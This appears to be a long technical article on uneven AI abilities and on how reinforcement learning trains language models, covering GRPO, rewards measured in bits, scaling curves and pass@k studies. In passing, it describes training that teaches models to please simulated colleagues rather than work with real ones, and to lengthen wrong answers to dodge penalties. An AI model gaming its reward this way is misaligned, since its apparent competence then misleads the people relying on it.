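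Lee thinks programming resembles walking because the skill carries over from training to real use. Python's rules are the same in a training container as in a company's software. But most office work involves other people, and nobody can simulate them well. This obstacle differs from Patel's, since a clone of an email program may be perfectly repeatable while the simulated colleagues who answer the emails behave nothing like real ones. A model could then become excellent at pleasing the simulated colleagues without learning to work with real ones.

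There is some evidence that models do less well at real work than their benchmark scores suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the organisation's standard for employees, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index. This fits Lee's account, but it would also fit any other account that predicts such a gap.

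Lee also expects that teaching object handling will remain slow and expensive. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* recounts that, in the same month, Anthropic showed robots under Fable 5.2's control unscrewing a bottle cap and solving a puzzle cube. We can't tell from a video of successes how often the robots failed, and RoboDojo is itself a simulation. Still, the model could do some tasks it hadn't been explicitly trained on, so perfecting a simulator for each task may not be the only way to close the gap.

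The gap explains little about the car-wash question, because a model reads and answers the question in text, just as it does in training, with no need for a simulated car.

### Habits that earn reward early

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a poor method because the method usually works. Suppose a lab trains a model to decide whether to walk on short errands, and walking is right for 95 out of 100. Early on, the model mostly guesses. It sometimes applies the rule "walk if it's near", and in one attempt in a thousand it works out what the errand requires. The rule earns a reward 95% of the time and guessing only half the time, so training makes the rule more common.

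Soon nearly every attempt uses the rule. If the model makes eight attempts at each errand, it typically gets eight rewards on each of the 95 ordinary errands and none on the five exceptional ones. Many training algorithms only compare attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from eight equal scores. The better method gains an advantage only if it turns up among the eight attempts at an exceptional errand. If the model uses that method in one attempt in a thousand, this happens on about one exceptional errand in 125, or one errand in 2,500 overall.

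The best reply is that the lab controls these numbers. If half the errands were exceptional and the model thought them through in a tenth of its attempts at the start of training, training would quickly favour the better method. So the argument is strongest where exceptions are rare in the training tasks and the model rarely tries the general method. How much a model can learn from a single reward also matters.

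It is also unclear how much of the observed unevenness comes from this process. A model could learn "short trips are for walking" from ordinary text before any reinforcement learning, since people often write it. The hypothesis explains little about cases where a model misreads a picture, because the error occurs before the model chooses a method.

### Small models whose training is known

Researchers can test such explanations directly on a small model by choosing all of its training data. Bhatia trained his puzzle-solving language model on a million random boards of the 15 puzzle, each with a solution from a "teacher" program. The model played exactly the teacher's moves on 2,996 of 3,000 new boards and solved two of the other four by a different route.

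He then gave the model a board that was one move from being solved. It played a few moves and lost by trying to move a tile that couldn't move. It did the same with a board that was already solved, and assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

The cause is that the model had almost never seen a nearly solved position written out as a starting board in training. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of completion, so a million random boards would probably include none. Every training solution passes through a nearly solved position just before the end, but only after a long series of moves.

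The 15 puzzle is easy to check and repeat, and the practice game is the same as the real one, so those three explanations don't apply. Bhatia didn't use rewards either. His choice of training data is enough to explain the failure, although he left things out by selecting at random, not on purpose.

Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, looked inside small networks for skills they might learn while learning another. Each network read a board of four records, and each record added a weight to one of five slots. The lower task was to add up the weights in each slot. The upper task was to predict what kind of board would come next. That depended only on a hidden switch and on whether the total in slot 1 was low, middling or high. A high total turned the switch on, a low one turned it off, and a middling one left it unchanged.

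Tsiokos trained the networks only on the upper task, without asking for the totals. He then fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to each network's internal activity to see which totals it could recover. The probe recovered the slot 1 total on 97–98% of boards, up from 26–37% before training. For the four slots not needed for the prediction, recovery fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. A more powerful probe recovered the unneeded totals about 38% of the time, so some of that information may have remained in a form that was harder to read. When he changed the upper task to require all five slots, the simple probe recovered all five totals on 88–95% of boards.

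The networks' predictions were almost perfect on average, but badly wrong after certain sequences of boards. In the worst cases, their probabilities were off by about as much as if they had the hidden switch the wrong way round. In a later set of runs, Tsiokos counted the boards that the networks put in the wrong category. Boards with slot 1 totals close to a boundary between categories make up less than 4% of all possible boards, but they accounted for 57 of the 58 miscategorised boards in one run, 289 of 328 in another and all 87 in a third.

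Gaps in the data were only part of the cause. Some networks also learned to output the totals, but at first this output didn't feed into their predictions. Connecting the two without changing the training data cut the number of misread boards in the three runs from 331, 725 and 637 to 117, 43 and 39. Training on extra boards near the boundaries, the obvious remedy for gaps in the data, did not help consistently.

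Tsiokos also found that a network could lose a skill through further training. He started with a network that added up the totals correctly in all 1,555 test cases and trained it further on prediction alone. After a single update with a standard training algorithm, it was right in 393, 5 and 518 cases in the three runs. A model may therefore be weak at a task because later training damaged a skill it had already learned.

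These networks had about 40,000 weights, while GPT-3 has some four million times as many, and Tsiokos ran each condition only three times. He leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way. Like Bhatia's puzzle, the experiment shows that a cause can produce unevenness, but measuring how much it contributes in a frontier model would require similar experiments on models with far more varied training.

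### The car wash again

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, studied the car-wash question in seven open models that are much larger than these but whose training they did not control. Six of the seven preferred walking. Distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal did when the researchers replaced phrases with contradictory ones, and 1.2 to 19 times as much when the replacements were neutral. The first range was widely reported, but the researchers now rely on a different experiment.

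That experiment varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly each model preferred "walk" to "drive". It did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that recognised that the car had to be at the car wash would prefer driving at every distance. Instead, all seven models' preferences changed with distance in much the same way for both errands, with a roughly constant shift towards driving for the car wash. The six models that failed switched from walking to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

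The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer for a poor reason. It only weakly favoured walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away, so the shift was enough to make it choose driving every time. Judged by the car-wash question alone, it would have looked like the only model that understood the problem.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this fault "salience bias", because the model gives more weight to the stated distance than to the unstated need for the car. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports preliminary measurements inside one open model, which suggest that the answer is fixed before the model writes out its reasoning. If so, the written reasoning would tend to justify the answer rather than produce it.

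Careful prompting can improve a model's score without necessarily fixing the problem. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no correct answers when asked the question 20 times without added instructions. When told to set out the situation and the task before answering, it was right 85% of the time. But driving was always the right answer in this test, so a prompt that made the model recommend driving for everything would have scored just as well.

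To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit reverses the right answer, such as changing a couch to a lamp in a question about moving something. All ten models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, chose the more laborious option when it wasn't needed, in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with 10% for people. Adding a prompt reliably improved results in only one of twelve comparisons, and the improvement was small.

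The ten models were usually right when the hidden condition applied, except in questions like the car wash, where something has to be brought along. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they said to drive only 46% of the time on average. Li and colleagues could see only the closed models' answers, so they could not repeat the distance experiment on those models. The companies have since released stronger models, but finding the same error in those would not show whether pretraining or rewards caused it.

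## How much can a model learn from one reward?

In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of tokens and receive a single number as its reward. If that number carries very little information, the model needs heavy practice to learn each skill, and labs have to choose which skills to train. That would help explain why models' abilities are so uneven. How much a model learns from the number depends partly on how the training algorithm uses it.

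### From rewards to changed weights

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy-gradient methods. The policy is the model itself, seen as a rule for choosing the next token. The gradient is the direction in which to move the weights so that the average reward rises fastest. For a problem *x* and a rollout with tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, it is

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\left[A\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\right]$$

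Here π is the probability the model gave to each token, and ∇log π is the change to the weights that would raise that probability fastest. 𝔼 is an average over many rollouts, and *A*, the advantage, measures how much better a rollout did than expected. Every token in the rollout becomes more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

To know what to expect, older methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, does without one. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) points out that a critic is typically as large as the model itself, so this is a big saving. GRPO has the model attempt the same problem several times, scores the attempts and compares each score with the rest of the group. The advantage of rollout *i* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by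 the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

In the earlier problem of counting the multiples of 3 or 5 up to 1,000, three of eight rollouts reached the correct answer, 467. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.77.

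Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped. Four of the wrong rollouts correctly added 333 and 200 but didn't subtract 66, and their negative advantages push down the addition along with the mistake. But the three correct rollouts contain the addition too. If we add up the advantages, the addition gets a total of about +0.8, while the subtraction, which only the correct rollouts contain, gets +3.9. (The real sums are messier because the same step appears in different wording and contexts.) So training can reinforce the step that mattered more strongly without anyone labelling it, as long as some rollouts include the step and others don't.

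A correct rollout gets more weight in the update when successes are rare. If only one of the eight rollouts had been right, its advantage would have been 2.65, and each failure's would have been −0.38.

GRPO also limits how far one batch of rollouts can change the model. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the favoured direction, the algorithm stops pushing it further. The original version also penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.

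Small choices in the formula can teach a model unintended habits. A common version divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets. This can encourage a model to make its wrong answers longer. *OR Else* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO, a corrected version that addresses a bias towards longer responses and uses tokens more efficiently.

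### When a group teaches nothing

The formula shows why a model learns nothing when all the rollouts in a group get the same reward: each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. For a pass rate *p* and a group of *G* independent rollouts, the probability of this is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

At a pass rate of 1%, all eight attempts in a group fail about 92% of the time, so only about one group in 13 produces any gradient. Doubling the group size to 16 requires twice as many attempts per group, and about 85% of groups still produce no gradient. At a pass rate of 99%, about 92% of groups of eight succeed entirely and also produce no gradient. At 50%, more than 99% of groups of eight produce a gradient.

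Even when a rare success occurs, the resulting update is unreliable. At a pass rate of 1%, the update usually depends on a single rollout, and training strongly reinforces everything in that rollout, including any odd phrasing or lucky guess. *SPEED-RL* (2025) expresses this unreliability as a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared size of the gradient divided by its variance. As the ratio approaches zero, the expected improvement from an update becomes negligible.

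Labs can avoid much of this waste by choosing problems that a model solves some of the time. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) tested leaving out groups with identical rewards and permanently dropping problems once the model solved them in at least 90% of its attempts. Both changes raised the level that performance seemed to be approaching. Neither helps with problems that a model almost never solves. One reason for mid-training is that it can raise the pass rate on these problems before reinforcement learning starts.

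### Counting the bits

Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to quantify this weakness in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He measured information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

Picking one token out of the 50,000 to 100,000 in a typical model's vocabulary takes about 16 bits. Some tokens are much more common than others, which reduces the figure to about 11. A model that has already learned a lot can also partly predict the next token from the preceding text, so Ord estimates that each new token carries about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

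As a check, Ord assumed that GPT-4 has about a trillion weights, or 30 trillion bits of storage, and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which also comes to 3 bits per token. He was surprised by how close the two figures were, but their agreement is weak evidence because the sizes are rough and storage space isn't the same as information learned.

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per rollout. DeepSeek's R1 model used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a school mathematics contest, and a later version used about 23,000. With rollouts of at least 10,000 tokens, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token. For agents working on longer tasks, Ord guessed a million output tokens per rollout, which would reduce the figure to a millionth of a bit. By comparison, 3 bits per token is 30,000 to 3 million times as much (Ord gives the range as 1,000 to 1,000,000). The gap grows as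 tasks get longer, and an agent that needed a month to finish a project would get at most one bit a month.

Ord suggests that reinforcement learning makes models very good at what labs train them on but adds little elsewhere, whereas pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind. He points to DeepMind's early game-playing systems, which became superhuman at individual Atari games but usually got worse at learning one game after training on another. If he is right, reinforcement learning should produce fewer surprise abilities like those people found in GPT-3 and GPT-4. Claude Fable 5.2's gains at controlling robots look like a counterexample, though we don't know which stage of training produced them.

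### The pass rate changes the count

As Ord notes, a rollout carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. A result that the model could almost have predicted carries much less. Suppose the answer to a question is a single token, and the model gives the correct one a probability of *p*. Seeing the correct answer then carries −log₂(*p*) bits. Learning only whether its own answer passed carries, on average, at most the binary entropy

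$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Pass rate *p* | Bits from seeing the correct answer | Average bits from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | about 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

At a pass rate of one in 100,000, the model would need roughly 90,000 pass-or-fail results to get as much information as it gets from seeing the answer once. Reaching a pass rate of one in ten takes four tenfold improvements, and each result provides less than half a bit of information throughout. If each improvement took a similar amount of training, a model learning only from rewards would spend most of its time getting almost no information. Pretraining makes these early improvements far more efficiently.

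Above a pass rate of 50%, the formulas give a higher figure for a pass-or-fail result than for seeing the correct answer, because they compare an average over success and failure with the surprise of one particular answer. At 90%, the figures are 0.47 bits and 0.15 bits. Suppose a model is 90% sure of one of two answers, and is right that often. Seeing the correct answer will carry 0.15 bits nine times in ten and 3.3 bits the tenth time, which also averages 0.47 bits. With more than two possible answers, seeing the correct one carries at least as much on average as a pass-or-fail result, and usually more.

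Attempts can also duplicate one another. The eight rollouts in the counting problem produced only three different final answers (467, 533 and one other). The checking program could have accepted any one of these or none, so there were four possible outcomes. The eight rewards together therefore carried at most two bits about the right answer, rather than eight.

### Richer rewards

For both kinds of training, all these figures are upper limits on the information a model receives, not measures of what it learns. Ord acknowledges that a model may not absorb all the information in its pretraining data, and that much of that information has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

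Labs can also use rewards that carry more information. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a score from 1 to 10 can carry up to 3.3 bits, a 16-bit number 16 bits, and 1,024 tokens of written feedback about 17,600 bits. The last figure assumes that every token in a vocabulary of 150,000 is equally likely, which would make the feedback gibberish. At Ord's figure of 3 bits per token for ordinary text, the feedback would carry about 3,000 bits. That is still thousands of times more than pass or fail, but a model can learn that much only if the feedback is accurate and the training method can use it. A finer score may add nothing if the grader can't reliably tell a 6 from a 7.

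Another option is to score each step. In the counting problem, a checker could then penalise the division error without penalising the correct work before it. With GRPO alone, it takes many comparisons to identify where an attempt went wrong. According to *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026), rewards for the final outcome are easy to compute but provide a weak signal, and denser rules provide more frequent signals. Models that score intermediate reasoning need extra compute every time they run. They can also be wrong, in which case training rewards steps that only look right.

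### Few bits, but about the task

One can also accept the count but question its importance. Most of the bits in a text have nothing to do with the skill a lab wants to teach, whereas a reward is almost entirely about that skill.

Suppose a model learns the counting problem from a written solution. The solution might begin with "Let's" where another author would write "We", and it might use a bulleted list. The model has to predict these choices too, and training gives every token equal weight. Only a handful of tokens describe subtracting the 66 numbers counted twice. In reinforcement learning, correct and incorrect attempts are about equally likely to begin with "Let's", so updates to that word's probability cancel out over time. Updates that make the subtraction more likely add up, because attempts that include it succeed more often.

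*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (John X. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument formally. A group of *k* attempts carries at most *k* × *H*(*p*) bits of reward, but over repeated sampling, features of the text that correlate with the reward accumulate while the rest average out. (John X. Morris is not the Morris behind the jaggedness index.)

The averaging takes many samples, though. If each of our eight rollouts had an even chance of starting with "Let's", the pushes on the word would balance exactly in less than 1% of groups. In every other group, training would make the word slightly more or less likely by chance. A single reward is therefore very noisy, even though it measures the right thing. We can't tell from the reply how many rewards it takes for the useful part to outweigh the noise.

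If the reply is right, reinforcement learning should improve a model within a few updates. It often does, but each update uses many attempts. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) improved two open models' mathematics with 200 training steps. Each step used 512 problems and 16 attempts at each, so the run took about 1.6 million attempts. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of how much practice a model needed.

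Labs can reuse problems, however. *Learning from Less* (2026) reports that, for models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, training on the same mathematics problems up to 25 times worked nearly as well as using new ones. This makes sense because the model writes new attempts each time and can learn something different from them.

The reply also suggests that reinforcement learning should beat imitation of worked solutions. It did in experiments by Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues when both methods could make only very small changes to the model. But the model had not written the worked solutions itself, so imitation may have done worse partly because their style was unfamiliar.

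A better comparison would train the model to imitate its own successful attempts, which also uses the reward, because the reward identifies the successes. If correct attempts earn 1, wrong ones earn 0 and the algorithm doesn't subtract the mean, the policy gradient for a problem points, on average, in the same direction as the gradient for imitating fresh correct attempts. So if reinforcement learning still did better, the number of bits per token could not explain it. The reason would have to be something like making failed attempts less likely, sampling new attempts more often or having less noise in each update.

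### How little has to change

If a run of reinforcement learning conveys few bits, a lab should be able to store everything the model learned in a small number of adjustable values. The company Thinking Machines Lab tested this in 2025 with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. For each weight matrix *W*, it trains two thin matrices *A* and *B* and uses

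$$W'=W+\gamma BA$$

where γ is a fixed scale. The rank is the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*. At rank 1, the add-on for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, has only about 3 million values.

In Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, reinforcement learning with a rank-1 add-on did as well as training all the weights on two sets of mathematics problems. The researchers had expected this because the rewards contained far less information than the add-on could hold. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits of reward, and the add-on had 3 million values. In supervised training, however, small add-ons fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity.

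The match shows that training 3 million values was enough, but it doesn't show the minimum needed. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues trained just 13. A fixed random mapping turns these values into changes throughout the model, so each one adjusts many weights at once. The whole update takes up 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 76% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Reinforcement learning on these problems raised its score to 91% with 13 trained values and to 95% with 120. Training it to imitate worked solutions reached only 83% with 13 values and 84% with 120, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

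The size of the first gain is uncertain. In another table in the same paper, the model starts at 88.2% on GSM8K, a baseline taken from earlier work, and training 13 values raises its score only to 91.8%. The test setup may therefore account for much of the jump from 76%. The average over six sets of mathematics problems is better evidence. It rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 values and to 53.2% with 196. Training the whole model raised it to 55.2%, so 13 values produced about two thirds of the full gain.

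The 208-bit limit is firmer than Ord's because it bounds what the add-on can store, whereas his bounds what the rewards could have conveyed. Even at one bit each, the roughly 90,000 rollouts in the GSM8K run could have carried far more information than the model kept. It needed so few bits because its original weights already provided nearly all the ability the task required. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues also note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. This is less of a concern for the Thinking Machines experiments, where the researchers chose Llama for that reason.

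These results make the low bit count much less concerning for mathematics, where a strong base model needs only a small adjustment. They would not carry over to a skill that the model lacks entirely. For example, 13 parameters could not store the vocabulary of a new language, and teaching one by marking random guesses right or wrong would take a very long time. Whether reinforcement learning can add abilities or only brings out existing ones is a separate dispute.

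### What more compute buys

A lab deciding how to spend its budget cares less about bits than about how much better a model gets with more training. Khatri and colleagues measured this in over 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, where a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. They found that the pass rate *R* follows an S-shaped curve as the amount of reinforcement-learning compute *C* grows:

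$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{R_{\max}-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

The pass rate starts at $R_0$ and approaches a ceiling of $R_{\max}$. At $C_{\text{mid}}$ the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* controls how steep the curve is. With *B* at 2, about what they measured for their best recipe, the model has made 1% of the gain at a tenth of $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99% at ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$. Almost all the improvement therefore happens within a hundredfold range of compute, and adding more compute after that barely helps unless something else changes.

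Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-weight model, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. But the ceiling depended on the training recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. A larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute. An apparent limit of learning from rewards can therefore be a limit of the software or the base model. The curve was measured on unseen problems from the same collection as the training problems, so their results don't show whether it would hold for unfamiliar tasks.

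In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord tried to estimate the returns to reinforcement learning for frontier models from charts that OpenAI had published. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, went from about 33% to 66% on a mathematics contest with 100 times more reinforcement learning. Letting the model think for 100 times longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. At the training chart's rate, the same rise would take 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. A later chart, which covered the training of both o1 and its successor o3, looked similar, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement-learning compute grew 10,000-fold.

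He then estimated that reinforcement-learning compute would have to grow by a factor of a million to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which had taken about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Labs had so far made good gains for the compute they added only because they started with so little reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, and multiplying that by ten adds relatively little to the total. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the whole training run use 5.5 times as much.

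Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) advises taking the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt", because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis and Ord was reading slopes from a handful of points. Epoch AI also notes that the recipe from Khatri and colleagues had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable tests, though at much smaller scales.

The slope matters a great deal because it determines an exponent. If it doubled, Ord's factor of 10,000 would become 100, and his factor of a million would become 1,000. That would still require a lot of compute, but no longer an absurd amount. Models have improved greatly since he wrote, but we can't use their progress to test his estimate without knowing how much compute each stage used.

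Researchers have since found more evidence that the returns depend on pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models on chess, where the researchers could control everything the models saw. The models first learned to predict moves from human games, then studied examples of written-out reasoning, and finally practised puzzles, earning a reward only if they got every move in a puzzle right.

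Over the tested range, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute added about the same number of points. Models that had seen more games in pretraining gained more points from each increase. A mathematics model with a billion weights showed a similar pattern. This fits the pass-rate argument, since a better base model succeeds more often and so learns more from its rewards.

Such curves don't extend forever. Cheng and colleagues fitted both a straight line (on a logarithmic scale) and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two runs, and the two fits were almost indistinguishable. When the runs continued to step 350, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Forecasts for mathematics were reliable at nearly twice the original compute, but those for coding and planning were less so.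 A lab therefore can't tell from steady early gains when they will stop.

How much extra compute appears to help can also depend on the measure. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two video games, without language models. The agents' average game scores did not grow predictably. But when the researchers rated the agents by Elo from head-to-head comparisons, each tenfold increase in compute added about 224 points in one game and 241 in the other. On the usual chess scale, a gap of that size means the stronger agent would win nearly four times in five. The best model size did not always grow with compute, however, and the researchers argue against expecting such laws to hold in every environment.

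### Inefficient per token, per unit of compute or per skill

People disagree about whether reinforcement learning is inefficient partly because they measure efficiency in different units. Per token, it is clearly inefficient when the only feedback is pass or fail at the end of a long attempt. Ord's exact ratio is uncertain, but even if he overestimated the useful part of pretraining's 3 bits per token a thousandfold, pretraining would still provide more information per token than a pass-or-fail reward after a million-token attempt.

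How much a model learns from reinforcement learning per unit of compute, compared with pretraining, depends on how much compute the lab has already used. Shen and colleagues found that for their 20-million-weight chess model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. These shares are above zero, so beyond a certain point, extra compute helped the model more when used for reinforcement learning than for pretraining on more games.

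That result was for success on a single attempt. When a puzzle counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, extra reinforcement learning did little for the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. Reinforcement learning might therefore be efficient for a lab that wants dependable answers, but not for one that wants the model to solve more problems over many attempts.

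The amount of training needed per unit of useful skill depends largely on how close the base model already is to having the skill and on which skills are counted. About 90,000 rollouts of school mathematics is a modest amount of training for a noticeably better mathematics model, even if the model learns nothing from nearly all of the tokens in them. The training is more worthwhile still if it also makes the model better at physics and accounting. If each new kind of problem needs another 90,000 rollouts, along with someone to write the problems and a program to check the answers, the work and computation soon add up.

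## Does reinforcement learning teach new abilities or sharpen old ones?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so it may only make the model more reliable at things it could already do sometimes. The experiments that trained just 13 values fit this view, at least for school mathematics. Researchers disagree about whether it holds more generally, and their debate centres on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds.

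### How training can raise one score and lower another

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. So

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The score for a set of problems is the average of the scores on each problem. Suppose a base model has a 2% pass rate on each of 100 problems, and after reinforcement learning it always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40.

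| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 16 | 28% | 60% |
| 46 | 61% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

After training, the model is far better for someone who asks each question once, but worse for someone who can run 256 attempts and check them all. If pass@256 measures what a model is capable of, the training taught it nothing new and left it able to solve 39 fewer problems.

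In practice nobody knows *p*. Researchers draw *n* attempts, count the successes *c*, and estimate the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* would include a success:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

When *n* and *k* are both 256, a single success makes the problem count as fully solved.

### The case that it only sharpens

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open base models with 7 to 32 billion weights to versions of the same models after reinforcement learning, giving each up to 1,024 attempts per mathematics problem. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.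 The same pattern appeared on programming problems and on mathematics problems with pictures.

More training widened the gap. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-7B on 821 olympiad-level problems that were not in its reinforcement-learning data:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model could solve. Of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics contest, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a batch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that its base model had missed, but failed on four that the base model had solved. The researchers concluded that current reinforcement learning does not expand the range of problems a base model can solve. By contrast,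 when a model of the same size learned from solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1, its score rose at every *k*. So small models can learn new methods, at least from a stronger model.

The paper's own tables suggest that, despite the headline result, reinforcement learning does not always narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Six algorithms were compared on the olympiad-level problems, and models trained with three of them solved 69.2% to 69.7% within 256 attempts, slightly more than the base model's 69.1%. The same three algorithms raised pass@1 from 10.2% to about 27% or 28%. They made the model much more dependable without narrowing its range, but they hardly widened it, since the largest gain was about five problems out of 821.

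### What a large number of attempts can show

Some successes are lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would be right once in a thousand attempts on average and have a pass@1024 of about 64%.

To find out how much guessing mattered, Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. For the school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25, and the trained model to 23 of 25. For the contest problems, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but the crossing also appears in programming, where a program rarely passes a full set of unit tests by luck, so guessing probably doesn't explain it.

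Deciding what counts as sound reasoning is difficult, though. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct uses the right method but makes two arithmetic errors. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924, then adds 437 and twice 234 and gets 805. Both totals are 100 too low, so the errors cancel in the subtraction and the model still arrives at the right answer, 73.

A success rate of one in 256 is also of little use unless someone can pay for all the attempts and recognise the correct one. That is realistic for a proof in Lean or a program with thorough tests. For a business plan or a medical question, where the right answer is harder to recognise, one right answer among 255 wrong ones is almost useless, so all the benefit would come from raising the success rate from 0.4% to 60%.

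No particular number of attempts, *k*, marks the true limit of a model's abilities. With enough attempts, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts are still practical. Conversely, a problem the base model never solved may still have been within its reach, since a model with a 1% pass rate fails 256 times in a row about 8% of the time.

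### Problems gained and problems lost

Pass@256 can fall even when a model learns to solve problems it couldn't solve before, because it measures only the net change in problems solved. Suqin Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore tracked individual problems in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems, going through the set 20 times, and tested it on 976 others. The base model had failed all 256 attempts on 265 of the test problems.

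After two passes through the training set, the model solved 70 of those 265 problems (26.4%) at least once. By the end of training, it solved only 38 (14.3%). By then it also failed on 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve, four times the number it had apparently gained.

The evidence for the gains is much weaker than the evidence for the losses. Of the 70 newly solved problems, 43 were solved only once in 256 attempts. If a model's pass rate hasn't changed and it succeeds once in total across two batches of 256, that success falls in the second batch half the time. Only three of the 70 were solved five or more times, the point at which chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Of the 152 losses, the base model had solved 32 at least five times.

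Suqin Yuan and colleagues blame overtraining. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of practically 100% on it, so more practice on that problem can only improve pass@1. The extra practice can also narrow the model to a few solutions, and most updates in ordinary training go to such problems. On two of the test sets, increasing the number of training passes from five to 20 raised the average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

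They tested this explanation by training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from these problems, so their variant penalises each wrong attempt, which makes those solutions less likely and others more likely. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder test sets.

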